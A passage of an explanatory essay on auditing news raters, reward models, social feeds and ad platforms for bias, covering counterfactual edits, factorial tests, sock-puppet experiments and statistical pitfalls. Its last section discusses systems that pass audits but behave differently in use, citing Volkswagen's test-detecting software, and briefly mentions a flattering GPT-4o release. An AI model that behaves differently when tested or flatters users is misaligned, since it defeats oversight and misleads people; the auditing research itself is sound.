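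The difference in objectives starts to affect the ratings when the inputs change. If the *Courier* publishes accurate stories for a year, P's rating will rise a great deal and Q's will hardly change. Steinhardt points out in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a model that omits an important attribute may predict behaviour well only until conditions change. For example, a model of drink sales that uses some other variable in place of the weather could fail once that variable no longer coincides with warm days.

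Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the consequences of an action change, the old data are compatible with any value for that action. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the outcome as well as on the action. For example, suppose a feed promotes a certain kind of story, which leads half the time to careful reading and half the time to an angry argument. The feed's choices reveal only the average value of the two results, say 0.5. Its objective might assign 1 to reading and 0 to arguments, or the reverse. If the audience changes so that these stories always start arguments, the value of promoting them could be 0 or 1, and the earlier choices can't show which.

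Defenders of effects-only audits can answer that the auditor should test the new conditions too. Steinhardt partly agrees, since he would judge an inferred value by how well it predicts behaviour across many possible situations, not just observed ones. A difference in objectives that could never affect any rating would not be worth finding. But a real audit covers a limited number of cases. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that such tests can find violations and establish bounds on behaviour under the tested conditions, but cannot identify a single objective if others would have produced the same results.

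The right remedy also depends on the cause. If the *Courier* is really 95 per cent accurate, giving P the correct figure raises its rating to 0.95. Giving Q the same figure raises its rating only to 0.63, so someone has to remove the penalty as well. If the *Courier* is really 60 per cent accurate, P needs no correction, and Q gives the right rating because its two faults cancel out. Correcting only Q's belief would lower its rating to 0.40. A developer could try each remedy and measure the result, but an outside auditor who can't change the rater would have to know the cause to recommend the right one.

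Whether responsibility depends on the objective is partly determined by what the rules forbid. Suppose P has a low opinion of the *Courier* only because other right-leaning outlets have made many errors. P and Q would both break a rule against any use of political leaning, even as evidence of accuracy, and a regulator could enforce that rule by measuring effects. If the rule allowed accurate predictions, as Haupt's definition of self-preferencing does, the regulator would have to find out whether P's belief was accurate and whether Q's rating reflected anything besides a prediction. Even proof of Q's penalty would not show whether the developer had chosen it or the rater had learned it from its training data.

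## What do controlled edits show about a rater that can be queried at will?

The case for black-box testing is strongest when the auditor can query the rater freely. The auditor can submit the *Courier*'s homepage, change only the masthead, submit it again in a fresh session, and repeat both steps a thousand times. Nobody can do this with a human editor, who would remember the first page. Because the auditor decides which masthead goes on which page, the test avoids the omitted variables that complicate studies of Google News. The method works for raters that start afresh with each query, but not for personalised feeds, which change with every visit.

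Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute on a reward model as

effect = E[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)].

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is a response with the attribute, y₀ is the same response without it, R is the score, and E is the average over many responses. If the rater's answers vary, the auditor also averages over repeated queries. The result can depend on the starting texts. For example, a famous masthead might add a lot to the score of a thin homepage and almost nothing to that of a good one.

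Changing an outlet's politics is harder to define, since a newspaper with different politics would publish different stories. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, avoid a similar problem with race by changing what the decision-maker sees. Their example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to bring charges. The effect of race is the difference in charging rates when the same report describes the suspect as black or as white. This isolates the prosecutor's decision, even if the police discriminated when they made the arrest. Similarly, if a search engine selects articles and a language model then chooses among them, editing the articles' labels tests only the language model, so finding no bias would not rule out bias in the search engine.

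### Varying several attributes at once

A masthead can suggest an outlet's accuracy, politics and size all at once. A factorial design varies these independently. Suppose the auditor attaches a short description to one fixed homepage, with two versions of each of four details:

- the name is the *Courier* or an invented one;
- fact-checkers found 95 or 70 of the outlet's last 100 stories accurate;
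- the outlet is conservative or progressive;
- it has 2 million or 20,000 readers a month.

Four details with two versions each make 2⁴ = 16 descriptions. To measure the effect of one detail, the auditor compares the average rating of the eight descriptions that have one version of it with that of the eight that have the other. The other three details are balanced between the two sets.

| Comparison | What it tests |
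|---|---|
| 95 accurate stories or 70 | Whether the rater responds to evidence of reliability at all |
| 2 million readers or 20,000 | Whether demand affects the rating when reliability is the same |
| Conservative or progressive | Whether lean matters when stated reliability and demand are the same |
| *Courier* or invented name | Whether the rater associates anything else with the name |
| The gap between conservative and progressive outlets at 95 and at 70 | Whether a good record earns less on one side |

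It is also worth including descriptions with no record. Suppose they produce these average ratings:

| | No record given | 95 of 100 accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Conservative | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Four-fifths of the gap disappears when the auditor states the record, which suggests that the rater was mostly using political lean as a proxy for accuracy. The gap might also shrink because scores near the top of the scale have little room to differ, so the auditor should check that it also shrinks for a record of 70. The remaining 0.03 could be a political penalty, or the rater may partly discount the stated record. Varying the amount of evidence can help distinguish these two explanations, within the limits that apply to raters P and Q.

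The design works best with obscure or invented outlets. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about the *New York Times*, so a description that calls the paper conservative may not override what the model learned from that text.

### The same text from a different source

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, varied one attribute, the stated source of a text. Four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contentious topics. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, while the others attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

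When no source was given, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of a rater with the model that wrote the statements. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in DeepSeek's model, which is itself Chinese, by 6.2 points over all topics and 24.4 points on international relations. On international relations, agreement fell by 14.2 points in xAI's Grok 2 but by only 2.6 in OpenAI's o3-mini. On the war in Gaza, agreement in DeepSeek's model was slightly higher for statements attributed to Chinese people. The topics an auditor chooses can therefore change the size and even the direction of an attribute's effect.

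The models also explained their ratings. DeepSeek's model rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 per cent when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 per cent when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of publicly funded healthcare 95 per cent from "a person" and 0 per cent from an American. Germani and Spitale infer that the models judge a statement from the viewpoint they expect its author to hold, and do not think the effect reflects hostility to Chinese people. If so, the models were partly answering a different question from the one the researchers asked. But the explanations may not describe what caused the ratings. An auditor could test the inference by telling the rater to judge only the argument and checking whether the gap closes.

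*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event. For each of 3,855 events, every model chose one of the three articles. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. To separate the effect of the outlet's name from that of the article's content, the researchers hid the sources in one condition and swapped them in others. The models chose right-leaning articles less often when they could see the source, and much more often when the articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, so part of the skew came from the source labels. Telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

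Without edits like these, a similar skew is harder to interpret. Yang and Menczer gave nine models only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites. The models' ratings agreed well with one another (an average correlation of 0.79) but less well with those of human experts (0.50). For 2,683 sites whose audience's politics were known, seven of the nine models were more generous to left-leaning sites than to right-leaning ones, relative to the experts. This measure of skew adjusts for expert opinion, so it has the weaknesses of any such adjustment. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, compares three models' ratings of 47 outlets with experts' ratings and with survey answers from different political camps.

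Yang and Menczer made one controlled edit, to the instructions. When they told the nine models to identify as Republicans, all of them favoured right-leaning sites. An auditor who tests a model with a neutral prompt may therefore learn little about a product that gives the same model a persona.

### Products, hotels and papers

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent experiment on sources, tested 12 language models as agents that search and choose on a user's behalf. The models searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The study first compared results that met the same requirements and found that every model tended to choose some sources and avoid others. Most favoured Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided Expedia.

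These preferences could have come from differences between the items. To test this, Song and colleagues paired equally suitable items, one from a source the model favoured and one from a source it avoided, and showed each pair with the original source labels and with the labels swapped, in both orders. Displaying the favoured source raised an item's chance of selection in all 36 combinations of model and type of search, though a few of the differences for hotels were not statistically significant. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase was 27 percentage points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, it was 65 points for products.

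A model might favour a source because it uses the name to guess missing information. When a shopper asked for a low price and the listings didn't include one, some models reasoned that the favoured shop was usually cheap. Song and colleagues tested this by adding the same suitable price to both products. The share of trials in which Tulu 3, a small open model, chose the favoured shop's product fell from 88 to 59 per cent. For Qwen3.5, a larger model, it fell only from 96 to 94 per cent. Guesses about price seem to explain much of Tulu's preference but very little of Qwen's. Qwen could still have been guessing about something else, such as delivery or returns, and an auditor can rule out only the guesses they think to test.

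Song and colleagues also showed how training can create a preference for a source. They trained three small models to choose the more suitable of two products, labelled with invented shops. One shop's label appeared on the better product in 80 per cent of the training pairs. When the models were then tested on equally suitable products, they chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time. When the label appeared on the better product in half the training pairs, the models chose the shop about half the time. The training rewarded only suitability, so the specified objective was sound. Relying on the shop's name would have been sensible if the models had known nothing else about the products, but they kept relying on it when the descriptions showed that neither product was better.

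### Edits that change too much

A name is easy to replace, but an auditor who wants to change an article's tone or political slant has to rewrite it, which changes other things too. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) met a simple form of this problem in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, an early study of how language models handle conflicting evidence. They gave models two web passages with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which one the model's answer agreed with. They then edited the passages to see what made them more persuasive.

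Since any edit might make a difference, the study compared each one with a meaningless edit, adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end of the passage. Relative to that baseline, adding scientific references had little effect or a negative one, while opening the passage with a sentence saying it was about the question helped substantially. The models tested, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, but the baseline is still useful. An auditor who changes a masthead could also change an irrelevant detail, such as the copyright notice, to see how far that alone moves the rating.

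A meaningless edit is not an adequate baseline when a language model rewrites the whole text, because the rewrite can change other features too. Reber and colleagues showed this by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measuring whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores, which it presumably shouldn't. GPT-4o rewrote each review to begin with a consonant, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after rewriting, so beginning with a vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points.

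The RATE method rewrites the text a second time to restore the original attribute. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, and the result still scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites' scores and leaves out the original's, so the estimated effect for this review is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across all the reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the estimate from a single rewrite got steadily worse.

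Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of everything else. A test of political slant could easily violate the first assumption. The rewriting model might make prose more strident when asked for a conservative version but not when asked for a progressive one. The conservative version would then be the more strident one in every comparison, whether it came from the first rewrite or the second. If the rater deducts 0.05 for stridency, RATE would show a 0.05 penalty against conservative articles even if the rater ignores politics.

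The correction matters for real reward models, which have a reputation for favouring long answers. In the models Reber and colleagues tested, simply comparing the scores of long and short answers suggested that length had large effects. RATE's estimates were much smaller, which suggests that the apparent bias may mostly reflect other differences between long and short answers. NCSOFT had built one of these models to correct biases in another, including a bias towards length. By RATE's estimate, the newer model improved on the older one by less than the simple comparison implied, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

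### Heckman's objection

Economists have sent employers matched job applications for decades. In 1993, Heckman and Siegelman raised an objection that applies even when the matching is perfect, which Neumark explains and replies to in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. Employers care about qualities that an application doesn't show, and they may believe that two groups are equal on average in these but that one varies more. If they interview only people above some standard, this difference in spread can look like discrimination.

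Suppose a news rater passes outlets whose quality it estimates at 0.7 or more. Its estimate is the accuracy shown on the page plus a guess about everything the page leaves out. The guesses average zero for both sides. But the rater knows more about left-leaning outlets, so its guesses about them vary more, with a standard deviation of 0.2 compared with 0.1 for right-leaning ones. If the guesses follow a normal distribution, the pass rates are:

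| Accuracy shown | Left-leaning outlets that pass | Right-leaning outlets that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 31% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 84% |

The rater applies the same rule to mediocre and good pages, but an auditor who tested only mediocre pages would report a bias against the right, and one who tested only good pages would report a bias against the left.

An auditor of an AI rater can often avoid the problem by asking for a score. In this example, pages that show an accuracy of 0.6 get an average score of 0.6 on both sides, because the guesses cancel out. The problem applies to decisions with a cut-off, such as "reliable" or "unreliable", and a similar one could affect experiments in which a model picks one item from several. Economists usually can't ask for a score, because they only see whether an employer calls an applicant back.

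For those cases, Neumark proposes varying the applicants' qualifications. In the table, raising the accuracy shown from 0.6 to 0.8 moves left-leaning outlets from half a standard deviation below the standard to half a standard deviation above it. The same change moves right-leaning outlets twice as far, from one standard deviation below to one above, so the spread on the left must be twice as large. The auditor can also work out that half the outlets on each side would pass at 0.7, so the rater holds both sides to the same standard. If half the right-leaning outlets passed only at 0.75, the rater would be penalizing them by 0.05.

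Like the table, this calculation assumes a normal distribution. It also assumes that the same qualification raises perceived quality equally in both groups. In one American study, better CVs raised the share of white applicants who got a call back from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent, but the share of black applicants only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent. Employers may have thought that black applicants varied more in ways the CV didn't show, or may have given them less credit for the same achievements. Researchers who vary several qualifications can partly check which explanation is right. A difference in spread should weaken the effect of every qualification by the same proportion, while discounting particular achievements would probably weaken some effects more than others.

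The objection affects real findings. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, found that only ten of the more than 80 experiments since 2000 had the data needed for the correction. The evidence of discrimination in housing remained after the correction. In the labour market, just over half of the estimates fell to nearly zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. A factorial test of a news rater already varies the stated record, so it would produce the necessary data with little extra work.

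### When may a rater use a source's name?

A well-controlled edit is direct evidence of an attribute effect, at least for the texts and instructions the auditor tested. It does not measure skew, which depends on the outlets the rater encounters in practice. Whether the effect is unjustified depends on what the rater may infer from a name.

Some rating tasks, such as judging whether an argument is valid or a paragraph is clearly written, depend only on the text. If changing the author's stated nationality changes the rating on such a task, the effect is unjustified whatever its cause, and an auditor can establish this with black-box access alone.

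A credibility rating is different, because a source's record is part of what the rater is supposed to judge. Yang and Menczer's models were given only a web address. A rater that ignored names would have to treat Reuters and a site that copied its layout as equally credible. The auditor therefore has to check whether changing the name shifts the rating by about as much as the difference in the outlets' records warrants, which still requires an independent measure of accuracy.

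Even when it is legitimate to infer quality from a source's name, a rater makes an error if it links the name to the wrong organisation. Five of Yang and Menczer's nine models mistook the website of the American Lyme Disease Foundation for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53 per cent when it was identified by its handle on X.

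Sometimes the use of a name looks like good judgement. In another experiment by Khan and colleagues, models chose papers for a seminar, and the researchers varied the journal while keeping the content equivalent. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for papers on health but only 19 per cent for papers on computer vision. A reader who can't check a medical trial might want an assistant to give weight to the journal, though a reader looking for overlooked work would not. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable.

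A misaligned objective is harder to establish than an unjustified effect. A factorial test could provide some of the evidence. The rater would have to respond strongly to accuracy, showing that it was capable of the task, but mark conservative outlets down by the same amount at every level of accuracy, on every topic and under differently worded instructions. Incompetence would poorly explain such a consistent pattern. The auditor would still have to assume that the rater believed the stated accuracy records equally for outlets on both political sides.

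## What do experiments show about live feeds and search engines?

Testing a social media feed is harder than swapping the *Courier*'s masthead. A feed chooses each post using the data it has about the user and what that user has already seen and done, and the user's reaction affects the next choice. Morosini, Cen and colleagues point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) that an auditor can't go back and see what the feed would have shown the same user with one detail changed. The auditor has to run a second account and watch what happens to it. Meanwhile, the feed keeps learning from its other users, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

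Search engines are easier to test than live feeds in that testers can remove most personalisation. The Economist could do this by repeating its Google News searches in a browser with no history. But it couldn't give Google an altered copy of the *New York Times* and ask for a new ranking, because a site's position also depends on how other people treat the real site. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which personalisation cuts users off from opposing views. But a search engine could avoid filter bubbles and still rank the *Courier* too low for everyone.

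Auditors of live rankers therefore usually vary the user instead of the item. They either assign volunteers to different feeds or create sock puppets, which are accounts that researchers control and that pose as ordinary users.

### The same behaviour with a different profile

If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old see different posts on X, the reason may be their ages or what they click on. To separate these causes, Morosini and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, run 1,120 accounts. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of political attitudes, and created 80 accounts for each. For every post, GPT-4o read the persona's description and chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

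The 80 accounts for each persona formed four groups of 20. One group was the baseline, and each of the others showed X a different age, gender or location, through the date of birth, display name or internet address. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same. A persona written as a young progressive could therefore look middle-aged to X but still behave like a young progressive. The effect of the profile is

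effect = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π],

where Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, s₀ and s₁ are the two profiles, and π is the rule for behaving. Comparing real users usually changes s and π together.

Accounts with the same rule may still act differently. If X shows an older-looking account different posts on the first day, the agent may follow different people, and the two feeds will drift further apart. The measured effect of the profile includes that drift, because the difference between the profiles caused it. Identical accounts can also drift apart by chance, so a single pair of accounts would prove little.

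X has an algorithmic feed, "For You", and a chronological one, "Following", which shows posts from accounts the user follows. The agents browsed both feeds from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election, and recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts. The researchers measured how much each profile change altered the gap between the two feeds.

Averaged across personas, the changes had little effect. Only two of 18 estimates were statistically significant. Looking older increased the algorithm's addition of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced its addition of polarizing posts by 1.6 points. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

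Behind these averages, the same change could increase one kind of content for one persona and reduce it for another. Of 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant, while about 13 would be expected by chance, and joint tests found effects on all six kinds of content studied. But 20 accounts in each group are too few to reliably identify which personas X treated differently, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. They also warn that X may use profile details differently for new accounts like theirs than for established ones.

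### What the algorithm amplifies

Comparing the agents' two feeds also shows what the algorithm adds. Amplification here means how much more common a kind of post is in For You than in Following, as a percentage. Figures in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Kind of post | Share of Following | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
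|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | (−6.1%) | (−1.4%) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | (−4.0%) |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Right-leaning posts made up about 15 per cent of the Following feed and 18 per cent of the For You feed. Both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts received more right-leaning posts in For You. If the algorithm had simply given users more of what they agreed with, left-leaning accounts would have received more left-leaning posts instead.

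The experiment doesn't show what caused the difference. Right-leaning posts may have attracted more engagement in the weeks after Trump's victory, or X may have boosted certain accounts. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so part of the difference could come from the pool of posts rather than their order. GPT-4o's tendencies could have contributed too, because the feed learned from its choices. Those tendencies should largely cancel out when two profiles of the same persona are compared, but they can affect the overall level of amplification.

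Researchers inside a company can measure amplification better, but better measurement may not be enough to explain it. When Twitter (now X) introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group to study tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, the algorithm increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of its left-wing rival. In Canada it increased the Conservatives' reach by 167 per cent and the Liberals' by 43 per cent, and in Britain it increased the Conservatives' by 176 per cent and Labour's by 112 per cent. There was no significant difference in Germany.

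Yet individual politicians' amplification was not significantly associated with their party. This is possible because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians who each reach a different 10 users, and the algorithm doubles each one's reach to 20. If they still reach different users, the party's combined reach rises from 20 to 40. If both now reach the same 20 users, it stays at 20. An auditor could therefore find a party bias or no party bias in the same data, depending on whether they measured a party's total audience or its members' separate audiences.

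Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties' different strategies on Twitter might explain the gap, but leave the cause open. The study predates Elon Musk's purchase of the company, so his politics can't explain it. People in the chronological group also saw posts shared by users of the ranked feed, so the algorithm still indirectly affected what they saw, and the measured amplification was probably too small.

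The 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues gives another reason to distrust the chronological baseline. They randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed was about 20 per cent more likely to show conservative posts and 3 per cent more likely to show liberal posts. It was 58 per cent less likely to show posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more likely to show posts from political activists.

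Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on policy priorities, the investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they turned it off. By the end, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. An established user's chronological feed may therefore reflect the algorithm's earlier influence, and an auditor who treats it as neutral will underestimate amplification.

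### Do users want what the feed shows them?

In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A platform could argue from this that its algorithm only predicts what users want, but likes are only one measure of demand. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 users. In February 2023, they collected the top ten tweets from each user's algorithmic feed and the top ten from their chronological feed, mixed them together, and asked the user about each tweet and whether they wanted to see others like it.

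Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed, so what users did differed from what they said they wanted.

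Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about 20 tweets per user by that user's answers. The re-ranked feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. The 20 tweets may have included few civil ones from opponents, but the result still suggests that a feed built on stated preferences could have a political skew of its own. An auditor who accepts user demand as a legitimate signal has to say which kind of demand, because the same feed may satisfy one kind and not the other.

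A feed may be able to hold users' attention without divisive posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers in a field experiment with 9,386 social media users. Four aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth aimed to improve knowledge of the news. The study reports that polarization can be reduced without lowering engagement.

The main question about YouTube has been whether its recommendations lead people to extreme videos or whether those people would have found them anyway. An ordinary sock-puppet study can show that YouTube recommends partisan videos, but not what a real user would have watched instead. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used real Americans' browsing records to make that comparison. Four automated accounts first watched the same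 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. Of the other three, one followed the top sidebar recommendation, one a random sidebar recommendation and one a random homepage recommendation.

Across 125 histories, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan on average than those watched by the account that copied the real person's viewing. The gap was small for people with centrist habits and largest for heavy viewers of far-right channels. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few stayed on the homepage longer.

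This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing typical users towards extremes when the experiment ran in early 2023. It doesn't apply to the period before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the effect of users' preferences from the effect of recommendations, because YouTube was already recommending videos to the real people when they chose what to watch. And a recommender can be more moderate than its heaviest partisan users while still favouring one side.

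### The dispute over TikTok

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with sock puppet accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia from April to November 2024. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Across 323 usable runs, some by accounts with no political history, Republican accounts received about 11.8 per cent more recommendations matching their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

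Demand could explain this if Republican videos were more popular. The researchers calculated what the accounts would have seen if TikTok had recommended videos in proportion to their likes, comments, shares, followers or combinations of these. None of the 48 versions came close to the observed skew, and most predicted a Democratic skew. Demand could also explain it if Democrats enjoyed Republican videos more than Republicans enjoyed Democratic ones. In that case, Republican videos with more comments from Democrats should have reached more Democratic accounts, but they didn't.

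TikTok could still be using a measure of demand that outsiders can't see. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that, to explain the skew, the difference between the parties' videos on such a measure would have to be 98 times the difference in likes. That makes the explanation less plausible, but it is weak evidence if the difference in likes was small. Reports in 2021 said that TikTok predicts how long people will watch a video, and someone may watch an infuriating video to the end without liking it. The skew came mainly from videos attacking the other party, which is consistent with a hidden measure of demand but doesn't establish that TikTok uses one.

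Comparing the number of posts about a topic on TikTok and a rival platform can't separate suppression from a lack of interest. Posts about Tibet might be scarcer on TikTok than on Instagram because TikTok suppresses them, and moderation guidelines that the Guardian reported in 2019 suggest that TikTok censored Tibetan independence and Tiananmen Square. But the platforms also have different users. Most American adults under 30 use TikTok regularly, compared with a third of all adults, and younger people may post about other subjects. Sock puppets avoid part of this problem, because the accounts being compared use the same platform in the same way, but the videos available to them still depend on who posts there.

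### Job adverts for equally qualified people

Advertising platforms let auditors vary the item as well as the user, because anyone can pay to place an advert. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) chose their adverts to rule out one legitimate explanation for a skewed audience, that more men than women are qualified for a job. They advertised pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications but whose existing workforces had different shares of women. For example, they paired delivery jobs at Domino's, where 98 per cent of drivers were men, with delivery jobs at Instacart, where more than half were women.

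Both adverts in a pair ran at the same time and targeted the same audience, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. If more men were online that day, or other advertisers were paying more to reach women, both adverts should be affected equally. A difference in who saw them would therefore come from the platform's delivery algorithm. The researchers ran each pair three times on each platform, asking the platform to show the adverts to people likely to apply. On Facebook they also used the "reach" setting, which is meant to show an advert to as many people as possible.

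| Job | Employer with more men / more women | Facebook, likely applicants | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, likely applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's / Instacart | 3 of 3 skewed | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia / Netflix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive / Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Facebook's algorithm reproduced the existing gender difference between the two workforces, showing the Instacart advert to a larger share of women than the Domino's one. Using the reach setting instead of asking for likely applicants reduced the skew but didn't remove it, so that request was not the only cause. LinkedIn's one positive result was barely significant and could be due to chance, since nine tests with no real skew would produce at least one false positive more than a third of the time. But the researchers could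 also have missed a small skew, because LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender. They had to infer it from location, which LinkedIn withheld for 31 to 43 per cent of views in the runs they checked.

Demand could still explain Facebook's results, since women may have been more likely to click on the Instacart advert. But US employment law permits preferences based on genuine job requirements, and Imana and colleagues argue that predicted engagement may not justify a gender skew. If they are right, the skew is unjustified whatever Facebook's algorithm was maximising. An earlier audit using paired adverts helped prompt a lawsuit by the US Department of Justice against Meta, Facebook's owner. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to deploy a system to reduce such skews.

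*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) shows that errors in guessing viewers' characteristics can hide a real skew. Suppose women make up 60 per cent of one advert's audience and 40 per cent of another's, but the auditor misclassifies a fifth of both men and women. The auditor will measure 56 and 44 per cent, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this.

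Comparing paired adverts doesn't show whether the algorithm reacted to the advert itself or to how people responded to it. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative*, separated these effects on Meta with three versions of an advert. The first was a control. The second looked the same to users but gave the algorithm hidden text aimed at women. In the third, users could see the text too. The hidden text raised women's share of views by 2.07 percentage points, and making it visible then lowered their share by 0.68 points. An ordinary test comparing the first and third versions would have found only the net increase of 1.39 points and understated the algorithm's response. The experiment doesn't show why the algorithm responded to the text, but most likely it predicted that women would click.

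## Can a system pass an audit and rate differently in use?

A black-box experiment measures how a system treats the inputs an auditor submits, at the time of the audit. Any wider conclusion assumes that the public uses the same system the auditor tested and that the tested inputs represent all the others.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently in tests and in use. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars recognised official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they didn't apply to normal driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by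 measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

A system can also rate differently in use without any cheating. An audit of GPT-4o finished in March 2025 would not have covered the flattering version that OpenAI released in April. A company may also add instructions to a model that an auditor tested without them, and these can change the ratings, as Yang and Menczer's Republican persona did. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites criticism that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study of its effect on polarization.

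### Rare faults

Suppose a news rater misjudges 1 article in 10,000, and an auditor submits 1,000 articles chosen at random. The chance that none of them triggers the fault is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905,

so the audit misses the fault about 90 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once, the auditor needs about 30,000 articles. A useful rule of thumb is that if n random queries reveal no faults, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 queries that is 0.3 per cent, or 30 times the true rate in this example.

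The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a fault when it appears. A low score for the *Courier* doesn't look wrong by itself, so each check takes at least one more query, with a different masthead. If an automated checker wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ratings, 30,000 queries will produce about 300 false alarms and three real faults.

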